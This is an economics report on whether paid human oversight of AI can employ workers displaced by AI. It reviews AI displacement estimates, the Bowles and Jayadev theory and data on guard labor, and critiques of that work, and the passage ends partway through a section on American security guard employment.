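# Can AI Oversight Jobs Absorb Displaced Workers? Evidence from Guard Labor, Compliance Work and Public Employment

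## What it means for a kind of work to absorb displaced workers

AI oversight work is paid human work checking, correcting, supervising or certifying AI systems. Examples include approving or rejecting a model's loan decisions and certifying that a hiring system meets a legal standard. As AI takes over office tasks, some people expect the workers who did them to find new jobs in oversight. They reason that the more AI an economy uses, the more people are needed to oversee it.

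The expectation that AI oversight jobs will absorb displaced workers draws on older kinds of work that also produce little themselves and exist to keep other activity in order, or that governments create when private jobs run short. The economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev use the term guard labor for work that keeps order and enforces claims instead of producing, such as that of supervisors, guards, police and soldiers. Compliance work is what people do to help the organizations that pay them meet legal rules and show that they meet them. Workfare is public support given on condition that the recipient does assigned work.

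The claim under test is that AI oversight can employ the people whom AI displaces, much as security and compliance jobs supposedly did for earlier generations. It rests on four premises:

1. Security, monitoring and compliance work grew where displacement or inequality rose.
2. That growth took in people who had lost work.
3. AI oversight resembles that work in the relevant ways.
4. AI oversight will remain human work on a large enough scale.

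Premises 1 to 3 make an argument from history. Premise 4 is a forecast, and history is a limited guide to it because one AI model can now check another's output. The easiest mistake is to infer premise 2 from premise 1, because when an occupation grows, it can seem that the jobless must be filling the new positions. If the historical premises fail, the conclusion could still be true. Oversight jobs might take in displaced clerks even if guard jobs never took in displaced factory workers, but the claim would then need direct evidence about oversight jobs instead of historical precedent.

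### Displacement and absorption

Displacement is the loss of jobs, or of hiring that would have happened, because a machine has taken over the work or because trade or demand has changed. A firm that stops recruiting junior analysts displaces people without dismissing anyone, so layoff counts don't include them.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) separates jobs lost to layoffs from jobs lost to reduced hiring, using a simulation in which 300 human job seekers and a number of AI systems apply for the same openings at 25 firms. When an AI worker cost 70 percent of a human wage, about 12 fewer humans ended up with jobs than in runs without AI. When Fofanah made firing so expensive that no firm dismissed anyone, about 5 of those 12 jobs still disappeared, so reduced hiring accounts for 5 and layoffs for the other 7. When AI cost exactly as much as a human, dismissals fell to zero but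 the loss grew to nearly 28 jobs, so counting only layoffs would have missed all of the displacement in the run where it was largest. Firms had less reason to expand, and AI applicants, which each applied to five firms per period while a human applied to roughly one, took openings that humans would otherwise have filled. The parameters are stylized and wages cannot move, so none of these numbers describes a real economy.

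Absorption is the hiring of displaced or never-hired workers into another kind of work. That work can grow without absorbing them. Suppose a country has 100,000 typists and 100,000 security guards. Over ten years, software eliminates every typist's job while the number of guards doubles. The new guards are 50,000 school leavers who would otherwise have gone into shops and warehouses, 30,000 former soldiers and 20,000 people who left jobs in transport. No typist has become a guard, but a chart of employment in the two occupations would look the same if all of them had.

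Some typists may benefit indirectly by taking the shop and transport jobs that the new guards left or passed up. Measuring that gain requires tracking individual workers, because it does not appear in the totals for the two occupations. Conversely, an occupation that is not growing can take in thousands of displaced workers if many people leave it each year, although each displaced worker gets a place that another applicant would have filled.

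### Four tests

Four questions help to tell useful growth from growth that leaves the displaced where they were:

- Scale: how many jobs does the work offer, compared with the number of people displaced?
- Access: can the displaced do the work, and will employers hire them for it?
- Quality: what do the jobs pay, and how long do they last?
- Source of demand: who pays for the work, and for how long will they go on paying?

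A recent survey shows why the number of new jobs is not enough to establish that displaced workers have been absorbed. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,250 American workers for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon in the summer of 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 6 percent had landed a job that did not exist before AI, such as data labeler or AI compliance specialist. That is about twice as many workers with new jobs as with lost ones, but the groups are small, at some 75 people and fewer than 40. The percentages also don't show whether anyone belongs to both groups or what the new jobs pay, and a question about losing a job misses graduates whom no firm hired.

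### Net absorption

Job programs raise a further problem, because the number of places a program fills is usually larger than the number of people it moves from joblessness into work. Some participants would have found a job anyway; their share of the places is the deadweight, d. Some places replace jobs elsewhere, as when a town puts program workers on street cleaning and lets its own cleaners go; their share is the crowding out, c. If G is the number of jobs created, net absorption N is

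N = G(1 − d − c)

If a program has 1,000,000 places, a deadweight of 0.2 and a crowding out of 0.3, then 200,000 participants would have found work without it and another 300,000 places replace other jobs. That leaves N = 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.3) = 500,000. If both shares were 0.1 higher, N would drop to 300,000. These values are illustrative; evaluators of public employment programs have tried to measure the real ones.

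The formula also applies to private employers. If an insurer hires ten people to review its AI system's decisions and pays for them by cutting ten posts from its fraud team, c = 1 and net absorption is zero.

The two shares must not overlap, or the formula removes the same place twice. It also treats every deadweight place as a complete loss, although a participant who would have found other work leaves that job open for someone else. Where jobs are scarce, N may therefore understate the benefit.

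### How much displacement AI has caused so far

The number of people who need absorbing is itself in dispute, and the published estimates measure different things.

The largest recent estimate, published in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US, is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005–2019 trend had continued, or about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to a lack of hiring, not to layoffs. The former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and the former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded RAISE US to help workers adapt to AI. It started with more than $500 million,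 and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

A gap like this combines the effects of every cause, and the researchers name higher interest rates and the reversal of the pandemic hiring spree as possible contributors alongside AI. Its size also depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing at its old pace. Their finding on job postings is somewhat more closely tied to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while it barely moved in the economy as a whole.

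*The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026), from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, tries to isolate AI's part and arrives at a much smaller number. It combines a score for how easily AI can replace workers in an occupation with an index, from economists at the International Monetary Fund, of how far AI can assist them instead. It estimates that AI reduced American payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the year to April 2026 and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. The jobs figure is net of a gain of about 9,000 a month in occupations where AI mainly assists people, which implies a loss of around 25,000 a month in the others. Elsie Peng, who wrote the analysis, thinks the true net loss is smaller still, because the estimate does not fully count hiring for data center construction or the extra demand from higher productivity and incomes.

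Sixteen thousand jobs a month is about 190,000 a year. Even if that pace had held in every month since April 2023, which is unlikely because AI systems were much weaker then, the total by November 2026 would be under 700,000, less than half of the white-collar gap. Either AI accounts for only a minority of the missing jobs or the Goldman Sachs method misses many of the jobs lost to AI.

The most detailed academic evidence concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for firms with over 26 million American workers. It follows a fixed set of firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment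 of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

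The 19 percent figure is a relative gap, and about half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that one in five young office workers has lost a job. The three economists call their results descriptive and note that the gap shrinks when they control for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that the gap is wider in the ADP sample than in national surveys. In a companion note, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), they add that estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of statistical model.

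French data show a similar pattern in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. Terminations had also declined, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI has raised unemployment among recent graduates. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied the class that entered the American job market in summer 2026, when AI use at work was perhaps wide enough to have a measurable effect. In the government's monthly household survey, unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older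 graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not searching raised the rate by nearly two points, but the increase in 2026 was still not significant. The survey is far smaller than the ADP records, so a modest effect could go undetected.

Both results can be right. If a graduate fails to become a junior analyst and takes a job in a shop, Fairlie and Wu count the graduate as employed, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count one fewer worker in an exposed occupation. If this is common, ordinary jobs are already absorbing some of the displaced, perhaps at lower pay. They are not absorbing everyone, since employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample was still about 2 percent below its November 2022 level.

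The cause is also disputed. A Brookings research review cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT, and that the timing fits rising interest rates better. Fortune (2026) reported that other critics blamed over-hiring at technology firms or distortions from remote work. McKinsey Quarterly cites an estimate by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who attribute much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, which makes novices harder to train. Brynjolfsson replies that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains after controlling for both interest rates and remote work. This weakens the rival explanations but does not rule them out, because Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was associated with occupations suited to remote work.

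Company announcements are weak evidence of whether AI is displacing workers. The Brookings reviewer points out that a chief executive can more proudly blame AI for a hiring freeze than admit to overhiring after the pandemic. Researchers at SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, note that some firms cut staff to free up cash for AI investment. A separate Brookings analysis of the whole economy found no large disruption, though it acknowledges that its method could miss small, local ones.

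On this evidence, AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people into American office jobs, though nobody has established by how much, and it has not yet caused mass unemployment. Those who need other work today are therefore mostly people with little work experience, which matters for the access test.

The number of displaced workers may grow much larger. In *Workforce in motion*, a study by the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that automation and other long-run changes may force about 11 million Americans (range 6 to 16 million) in declining occupations to find new work over the next decade. They expect the economy to create more jobs than it loses, but only about one worker in seven could move into a growing job with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certification. More than 70 percent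 of the shrinking employment is in the two lowest-paid fifths of jobs, while about 60 percent of the growing employment is in the two highest-paid fifths.

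## Guard labor: what it counts and how it varies with inequality

The idea that security and monitoring work grew where displacement or inequality rose comes mainly from Bowles and Jayadev. In publications between 2004 and 2014, they counted the people who keep order in the American economy and in other rich countries, and found more of them where incomes were less equal. If AI widens the gap between rich and poor, one might therefore expect it to create jobs for people who watch, check and enforce, but whether that follows depends on whom Bowles and Jayadev counted.

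### What the definition takes in

Bowles and Jayadev (2004), in *Guard Labor*, start from the economist Vilfredo Pareto's distinction between using effort to produce goods and using it to appropriate goods that others have produced. To appropriation they add the work of preventing it. They call all of this unproductive, a term from the classical economists that can apply to useful work. A night watchman may save a warehouse owner a lot of money, and a country without police might produce very little. The watchman is still unproductive in the classical sense because guarding is not an ingredient of anything the warehouse sells. Unlike a welder's effort, the watchman's does not enter the firm's production function, the formula that relates a firm's inputs to its output.

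Their count covers supervisors, private guards, police, the staff of courts and prisons, soldiers, civilian employees of the Department of Defense and workers who make military equipment. It also covers prisoners and the unemployed. The journal article that followed, *Guard labor* (Jayadev and Bowles, 2006), kept the same groups. Jayadev and Bowles wanted to add the makers of locks, security systems and privately owned guns, but had no data on them.

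Many jobs combine guard labor with production. A foreman does guard labor when he reports a worker for slacking and productive labor when he works out why a press keeps jamming. Bowles and Jayadev accept that most work is mixed in this way, and that their model describes an imaginary world in which supervising is somebody's entire job. The statistics, however, have to count the foreman entirely as guard labor or not at all. Teachers are left out of the count, although they train children to follow rules, which makes the rules easier to enforce later, as well as passing on skills that the economy needs.

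GOOD, an American magazine, asked whether a celebrity's lawyer on retainer or the average corporate lawyer is guard labor, as a celebrity's bodyguard plainly is. By the definition, a lawyer who sues to recover a debt is enforcing a claim. A lawyer who drafts the license under which a factory makes another company's drug is closer to production, though the license also protects the patent owner. The count includes people who work for the courts but does not list lawyers in private practice, so it probably misses the lawyer who sues to recover a debt.

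Reviewing a colleague's code before it goes into a product is the closest case to AI oversight. A reviewer who finds that a program applies the wrong tax rate improves the product, so the review is as productive as the programming. Review protects property instead when the reviewer is looking for hidden code that would let the colleague copy customer records. A clerk who corrects invoices that an AI system has misread is doing productive review. Much AI oversight is therefore not guard labor by Bowles and Jayadev's definition, even when the overseer's title is supervisor.

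The totals depend heavily on who counts as a supervisor, because supervisors are the largest group. For most years, Bowles and Jayadev used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the American government's catalogue of jobs, to pick out jobs whose holders deal mainly with people and have authority over them. By this method, supervisors made up 11.7 percent of the labor force in 1979. They compared this with a survey for 1980 by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, which asked workers what authority they had. About 19.7 percent had more than one subordinate and decided what those subordinates did, with which tools or how fast. Some 15.4 percent could affect subordinates' pay, promotion or dismissal, and 10.6 percent had both kinds of authority.

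Bowles and Jayadev are reassured that the 10.6 percent figure is close to their own estimate. The census category of managers and administrators is also close, at 11.2 percent. These totals are similar, but the groups of people they count differ more. In Wright's survey, 15 percent of managers reported no supervisory authority, while more than half of professionals and technicians and two-fifths of craft workers reported some. Depending on the question asked, one in ten or one in five American workers was a supervisor in 1980.

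### Why firms pay for monitoring

The count of guard labor follows from a model of an economy with owners, workers and a government. Owners hire identical workers to make a single product and want their wealth to grow as fast as possible. A contract can fix a worker's hours but not the worker's effort, so owners need another way to secure it.

At the start of each period an owner announces a wage w, an amount of monitoring m for each hour of work, and a rule for dismissals. The probability of dismissal, t, falls when the worker puts in more effort e and rises when the owner monitors more. The worker then decides how hard to work. Let v be the lifetime value to the worker of having the job, and z the value of losing it and joining the unemployed. The worker settles on the level of effort at which

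u_e = t_e(v − z)

Here u_e is the change in the worker's well-being from one more unit of effort, and t_e is the resulting change in the probability of dismissal. Both are negative because effort is tiring and makes dismissal less likely. The difference v − z, which Bowles and Jayadev call the employment rent, is what the worker would lose if dismissed.

Suppose the job is worth $20,000 more to the worker than unemployment (the rent), and one more unit of effort lowers the chance of dismissal by 5 percentage points. That unit is worth $20,000 × 0.05 = $1,000 to the worker, who will supply it if that outweighs the fatigue and boredom. If the owner hires supervisors who notice slacking more reliably, so that the same effort lowers the chance of dismissal by 7.5 points, it is worth $1,500. A raise that lifts the rent to $30,000 also makes it worth $1,500. Higher unemployment increases the rent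 at no cost to the owner, because dismissed workers take longer to find another job and z falls.

The owner wants the most effort for each dollar spent, which means the highest possible value of e/(w + m). Setting its derivatives with respect to w and m to zero gives

e_w = e/(w + m) = e_m

where e_w and e_m are the additional effort that one more dollar of wages and one more dollar of monitoring would bring. If a dollar of monitoring bought three units of effort and a dollar of wages only one, the owner would move money from pay to monitoring until both bought the same amount. Each must also equal the average effort per dollar, because as long as an extra dollar buys more than the average it is worth spending.

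Wages and monitoring are both costs to the owner, but a higher wage costs society nothing because it only moves money from owner to worker. Monitoring uses the labor of supervisors who could have been producing something. Bowles and Jayadev conclude that firms monitor too much and pay too little, because with higher wages they could have had the same output from fewer supervisors.

Arnold Kling, on the economics site Econlib (2007), rejects this view of supervisors. He argues that if supervision did not raise output, a firm could profit by supervising less, and a worker whose boss only takes from them could quit and become self-employed. He prefers the view of the economic historian Douglass North, who estimated that about half of American output consists of processing transactions. North thought that supervisors and others in this work add value because they make property rights function.

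Kling's argument is only partly right. In the model, supervision does raise output, because workers who expect to be caught slacking work harder. The objection to supervision is that higher pay would get the same effort with less waste. Many workers also lack the savings to become their own boss, though owner-drivers did compete successfully with trucking companies on some routes before trip recorders let the companies check how their employees drove. Kling's argument is stronger on the everyday work of supervisors. Bowles and Jayadev themselves suggest that supervisors in rich countries may spend part of their time on training and solving problems, and to that extent the count of guard labor includes productive work.

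In the model, monitoring is profitable because workers have something to lose if they are dismissed. An AI system has no wage and no worse alternative to fear, so an owner gains nothing by threatening it with dismissal. Overseeing it can be worth paying for only because the overseer finds errors or the oversight satisfies rules, and these are different sources of demand from the one Bowles and Jayadev describe.

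### Police, prisons and the level of employment

The model's government taxes profits at a rate τ and spends the money on police, prisons and defense. The growth rate of owners' wealth, k, is what remains of profit after tax, less what owners lose to theft and confiscation:

k = (1 − τ)π(h) − δ(h, τ)

Here h is the level of employment, π the profit rate and δ the share of wealth that owners lose in each period. Losses fall when the government spends more on enforcement or when more people have jobs. Profit first rises with employment, because factories are busier, then falls as the economy nears full employment, because workers who could easily find another job are expensive to motivate.

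Bowles and Jayadev ask which tax rate and level of employment would make owners' wealth grow fastest if owners acted together or a state acted for them. Wealth grows fastest at the tax rate where one more point would prevent only as much loss as it costs in profit, or π(h) = −δ_τ. Suppose profits are 10 percent of wealth. With a 20 percent tax on profits and losses of 2 percent of wealth, wealth grows by 8 − 2 = 6 percent. If a 25 percent tax cuts losses to 1.2 percent, growth rises to 7.5 − 1.2 = 6.3 percent. If a 30 percent tax cuts them only to 0.9 percent, growth falls to 7 − 0.9 = 6.1 percent, because the extra police cost more than they save. The level of employment that makes wealth grow fastest is somewhat above the level at which profits peak, because people with jobs steal less.

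This economy has no machines, so it doesn't directly concern AI, but it does suggest how mass job loss could both raise and lower demand for guard labor. Bowles and Jayadev note from studies in several countries that property crime rises with unemployment, which is a reason to hire police and guards. But unemployment also makes the remaining workers more afraid of dismissal, so firms can get the same effort with fewer supervisors. Since supervisors far outnumber guards, mass layoffs could reduce paid guard labor overall. Some of the differences between countries around 2002 fit this pattern. The United States had less than half the unemployment rate of Spain or Greece and 50 percent more supervisory labor. Sweden's unemployment rate was one and a half times Norway's, and it had two-fifths less supervisory labor.

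### Counting people who have no job

Prisoners and the unemployed belong in the count because, in the model, dismissal frightens workers only if they risk unemployment, and the law deters theft only if some thieves go to prison. The choices of τ and h that determine the number of guards also determine how many people are in prison or out of work. Including them is consistent with Bowles and Jayadev's purpose of measuring how much of its population a society uses to uphold its distribution of property.

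Because this measure of guard labor includes the unemployed, it rises when displaced workers fail to find new jobs. In a labor force of 1,000 people, of whom 200 are supervisors, guards or soldiers and 50 are unemployed, guard labor is 250 people, or 25 percent. If a factory installs new machines and dismisses ten assemblers, guard labor rises to 260 people, or 26 percent, although nobody has hired a guard. Someone who sees only the percentage could conclude that order-keeping work had grown as machines displaced workers, when the whole increase consists of the displaced workers themselves.

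Only paid guard labor, which leaves out prisoners and the unemployed, can show whether guard labor provided jobs. Even this measure can mislead when it is expressed as a share of employment, because the ten layoffs raise the share from 200 in 950 to 200 in 940 even though the number of guard jobs stays the same.

Bowles and Jayadev's American figures run from 1890 to 2002. In the table below, the column for guards, soldiers and prisoners is Bowles and Jayadev's total minus supervisors and the unemployed. All figures are percentages of the labor force.

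| Year | Supervisors | Guards, soldiers and prisoners | Unemployed | Total guard labor | Total without the unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| 1929 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 1948 | 9.8 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 18.9 | 14.2 |
| 1966 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 20.9 | 16.4 |
| 1979 | 11.7 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 23.4 | 16.7 |
| 1989 | 13.2 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 24.9 | 18.6 |
| 2002 | 15.7 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 26.1 | 21.3 |

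Kling quotes a 2007 article in which Bowles and Jayadev use the total to say that roughly one American in four does guard labor and that the share has quadrupled since 1890. The growth looks larger without the unemployed, who made up 70 percent of the total in 1890 and less than a fifth of it in 2002. The rest of guard labor grew about twelvefold, from 1.8 to 21.3 percent. Leaving out prisoners as well, Bowles and Jayadev put the American share at roughly one employee in five.

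On these figures, paid guard labor rose by 20.1 percentage points over 112 years, and supervision accounts for 14.9 of those points. But supervisors went from 1.4 percent in 1929 to 9.8 percent in 1948, then stayed level until 1966. Bowles and Jayadev used the census category of managers and administrators up to 1929, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* from 1948 to 1989, and the census again for 2002. They report that the two sources agree closely in the years they compared. Even so, the sevenfold increase between 1929 and 1948 looks at least partly like a product of the change in source, and it makes up about two-fifths of the total growth.

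The timing also makes it hard to treat inequality as the main force behind the long rise in guard labor. American inequality fell for much of the period in which guard labor rose. Total guard labor rose by 14 points between 1929 and 1966, but by only 2.7 points between 1979 and 2002, when inequality was rising.

The numbers of guards and prisoners fit the history of inequality better. The armed forces, including defense employees, fell from a peak of 5.4 percent of the labor force in 1966 to 1.5 percent in 2002, so guards and prisoners together must have grown from about 1.1 to 4.1 percent. Some of that growth is in the number of prisoners, which adds jobs only for the people who guard them. The share of guards working for private employers rose from 28 percent in 1890 to 47 percent in 2002.

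Part of the century's growth in guard labor also reflects a change in who keeps order, and may not mean that more order-keeping goes on. Bowles and Jayadev point out that earlier communities relied on gossip, shunning and occasional violence, in which nearly everyone took part. A town that hires a constable to do what neighbors used to do adds to guard labor without necessarily increasing the total effort people spend policing one another. This weakens the claim that societies waste more labor on enforcement than they once did. It matters less for whether guard labor can absorb displaced workers, because the constable has a job even if neighbors once did the work.

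The two economists measured guard labor only in years near the peak of a business cycle, so their series can't show whether guard work grew in recessions, when the most people might have needed it.

### Comparisons between countries

Bowles and Jayadev had no usable figures on police and private guards for other rich countries, so their comparison of 18 countries counts only supervisors, soldiers, prisoners and the unemployed. By this measure, Switzerland has the least guard labor, at 9.7 percent of the labor force, and Greece has the most, at 24.0 percent. Sweden has 10.9 percent and the United States has 22.2 percent.

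Countries have high guard labor totals for different reasons. In the English-speaking countries the reason is supervisors, whose share of employment in the United States is three times Sweden's 4.4 percent. In southern Europe it is unemployment, which is largely why Greece ranks above the United States. Kling suspected that this was also why the two economists had held up Sweden, and not France, as the favorable example.

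In their 2004 paper, Bowles and Jayadev found a correlation of 0.91 between guard labor and inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same income and rises as incomes spread apart. In their 2007 article, the correlation was only 0.40. Squaring these correlations shows that inequality statistically accounts for 83 percent of the variation in guard labor in the first paper and 16 percent in the second.

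Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of countries. The 0.91 is based on the eight countries with data on both inequality and polarization: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Half are English-speaking countries with wide income gaps and many supervisors, and the other half are northern European countries with narrower gaps and fewer supervisors. Two clusters like these produce a high correlation almost by themselves, whatever the reason they differ. A larger sample adds countries such as Spain and Greece, where guard labor consists largely of the unemployed. According to the 2004 paper, adding all the advanced economies leaves the basic result unchanged. That may be true of the direction of the relationship, but a correlation of 0.40 is much weaker, and with 18 countries it would not be statistically significant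 at the usual 5 percent level, which requires about 0.47.

Supervisors account for nearly all of the 2004 result, and on their own they have a correlation of 0.71 with inequality. The data don't include guards or police, so they can't show whether unequal countries have more of them. The dates also differ, since the inequality figures are averages for 1970 to 1990 and the guard labor figures are from around 2002.

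Polarization, the degree to which a population splits into groups with similar incomes within each group and very different incomes between them, has a correlation of 0.94 with guard labor in the same eight countries. In later work the two economists also found more guard labor where political conflict was greater, and less where people regarded their political institutions as legitimate.

Bowles and Jayadev (2008), in *The Enforcement-Equality Trade-off*, treat income transfers as another way to maintain social order, alongside police and surveillance. Governments that redistribute more should therefore need less enforcement, and countries with generous welfare states should have fewer people in guard labor, as the Scandinavian countries do. If so, better support for displaced workers would reduce the need to hire some of them as guards.

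Bowles and Jayadev warn that these associations don't establish causes, because guard labor, unemployment and the distribution of income all affect one another in their model. They say that the patterns can "suggest questions, not answers." They also caution that customs may explain some of the differences between countries. The share of the labor force in guard labor is more than twice as large in the United States as in Switzerland, but a Swiss resident kept awake by a party may be more likely than an American to knock on the neighbor's door instead of calling the police. A later article gives the similar example of jaywalking in Germany, where pedestrians enforce the rule themselves.

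Supervisors' share of employment varies widely among poorer countries, with no obvious pattern. Among 27 low- and middle-income countries in 2000, it ranged from 1.8 percent in Namibia to 12.6 percent in Estonia, and the 13 formerly communist countries in the group differed widely among themselves. World Bank surveys of 626 African manufacturing firms in the 1990s suggest that differences in industry alone do not explain this variation. In food processing, supervisors were 9.5 percent of employees in Zambia and 1.8 percent in Ghana. After adjusting for the mix of industries, Bowles and Jayadev still found two and a half times as much supervision in Zambia as in Ghana. If firms making similar products differ this much in how many supervisors they employ, the nature of the work does not determine the number of overseers, and there is little reason to expect a fixed ratio for AI either.

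### Guards without the supervisors

A decade after their first count, Bowles and Jayadev (2014) made their argument in the New York Times with a much narrower measure of guard labor. It is based on an official occupational group called protective services and leaves out supervisors, prisoners and the unemployed. In a passage reproduced by The Society Pages, a sociology site, they acknowledged the change and added that they had not counted the doormen of upscale apartment buildings or the makers of gates and locks.

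The narrower measure is closer to what most people would picture as paid guard labor, and it changes the comparisons. The American share is four times the Swedish share, compared with about twice under the older count. Britain was close to the United States in the 2004 comparison but uses substantially less guard labor in the 2014 one. The estimate of long-run growth also changes. The Santa Fe Institute, where Bowles works, summarized the article as finding a fivefold rise since 1890.

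The business news site Quartz objected that readers would picture security guards, when the category also includes police officers, detectives, firefighters and animal-control officers. Private security guards made up only about a third of it. Between 2003 and 2013, American employment in protective services rose by 274,000 jobs, or 9.2 percent. Security guards accounted for 105,070 of the new jobs, but police numbers grew faster.

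Guard employment grew by 105,000 jobs in ten years. Goldman Sachs attributes 16,000 job losses a month to AI, and at that rate losses would exceed the ten-year gain in less than seven months. The Burning Glass Institute estimates that 1.5 million white-collar jobs are missing. There were slightly more than a million guards in 2013, so doubling their number would not have filled that gap, even if every new guard had been a displaced office worker.

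Quartz also offered other reasons for the growth. Richer countries have more casinos, which need surveillance staff. Owners of sports arenas may hire guards because they fear lawsuits, and richer governments can pay for more detectives and fire crews. In reply to the first point, Bowles and Jayadev noted that Sweden's living standards rival America's, yet it has a quarter of the guard labor. They similarly pointed to Britain in response to the suggestion that ethnic diversity is responsible. A single example like Sweden shows that a wealthy society need not employ many guards, but not that wealth has no effect. The comparison with Sweden also doesn't address the point about lawsuits, since people may sue more readily in one country than in the other.

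Comparing American states removes some of these differences, because they share a federal government and much of their culture. Bowles and Jayadev reported that New York and Louisiana, where inequality is high, employ twice as many security workers, relative to their labor forces, as Idaho and New Hampshire, where it is lower. Four states picked from fifty are weak evidence, and New York differs from Idaho in other ways that might matter, such as how many people live in cities.

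Geloso and Kufenko (2017), in *Inequality and Guard Labor, or Prohibition and Guard Labor?*, suspected that the war on drugs explained part of the pattern. Dealers cannot take disputes to court, so they settle them by violence. The violence spills over into the neighborhood and erodes trust, and ordinary businesses respond by hiring guards. Using data from all fifty states and the District of Columbia, the two economists tested how the number of guards per 1,000 inhabitants in 2013 varied with inequality, with urban density, and with state and local spending on enforcing drug laws in 2008.

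Only one of the six inequality measures tested had a significant effect. It was a Census Bureau Gini coefficient based on household incomes, and a state one standard deviation higher on it had about 20 percent more guards. Measures based on tax returns or individual incomes had no detectable effect. Spending on drug enforcement was significant in all six versions of the test, and a rise of one standard deviation went with about 13 to 15 percent more guards.

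This is good evidence that the link between guards and inequality is fragile, at least across states in a single year. The evidence for Geloso and Kufenko's own explanation, drug enforcement, is weaker than they suggest. In five of the six versions, drug enforcement is significant only at the 10 percent level. Their controls include income, poverty, gun ownership and deaths from drug poisoning but no crime rate, and a state with more crime is likely to spend more on police and hire more private guards, whatever its drug policy. Where inequality did have an effect, it was larger than the effect of drug enforcement. Geloso and Kufenko offer their account as a complement to Bowles and Jayadev's, and say that a proper test would follow the states over time.

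They were less successful at explaining the number of supervisors. After excluding everyone in law enforcement, they found no significant relationship between drug enforcement and supervisors per inhabitant, and only a small one with supervisors per worker. They had expected this because supervisors watch only employees, while guards protect a shop from anyone who walks in. For the same reason, it is risky to treat supervisors and guards as one kind of labor with a single cause.

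### Newer evidence

Few researchers have followed this up. Nobody appears to have published a study that tracks guard labor in many countries over several decades, which would help separate the effect of inequality from lasting national differences. The most recent substantial work, *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States* (Petach and Wilson, 2024), compares commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most people both live and work.

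Petach and Wilson count occupations devoted to what they call labor extraction, meaning work that gets effort out of other workers. The share of the labor force in such jobs rose from 19.5 percent in 1950 to 29.4 percent in 2017. Because they count only employed people, prisoners and the unemployed do not account for any of the increase. Their estimates are higher than those of Bowles and Jayadev, who put the share at 14.2 percent in 1948 even with prisoners included, so the two pairs of researchers evidently define guard labor differently.

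Guard labor was more common in zones with greater household income inequality and higher measures of racial animosity, and less common where more workers belonged to unions. These are correlations, but they come from far more places than the eight countries of 2004, and they support the view that inequality and guard labor tend to occur together within the United States. They do not show that guard jobs appeared where other jobs had disappeared. A zone could have many guards and high inequality simply because it contains a rich city.

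Petach and Wilson also found that when the share of a zone's labor force in supervisory jobs rose, the wages of workers who were not supervisors fell. Bowles and Jayadev's model offers an explanation. Owners can get effort by monitoring workers or by paying them enough that they want to keep their jobs, so an owner who monitors more can pay less. A displaced worker who found a job in such a zone was more likely to be among those whose wages fell, because even by the broadest count about seven in ten people in the labor force were not doing guard labor.

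## Whether security jobs took in people who lost other work

Head counts can show whether security work grew while other jobs were disappearing. Finding out whether the people who lost those jobs, or never got them, became guards requires records of what guards did before or where laid-off workers went, and those records are much scarcer.

### American guards since 2000

Bowles and Jayadev measured guard labor only near the peaks of business cycles, but annual figures exist for part of it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* (2026) counts people who work full time as security guards or casino surveillance officers, based on the American government's household survey. There were 750,000 in 2007, just before the financial crisis reached the job market, and 835,000 in 2010. Over roughly the same period, American payrolls shrank by about 8.7 million jobs. If all 85,000 additional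 guards had lost a job in the recession, guard work would have taken in about 1 percent of the loss.

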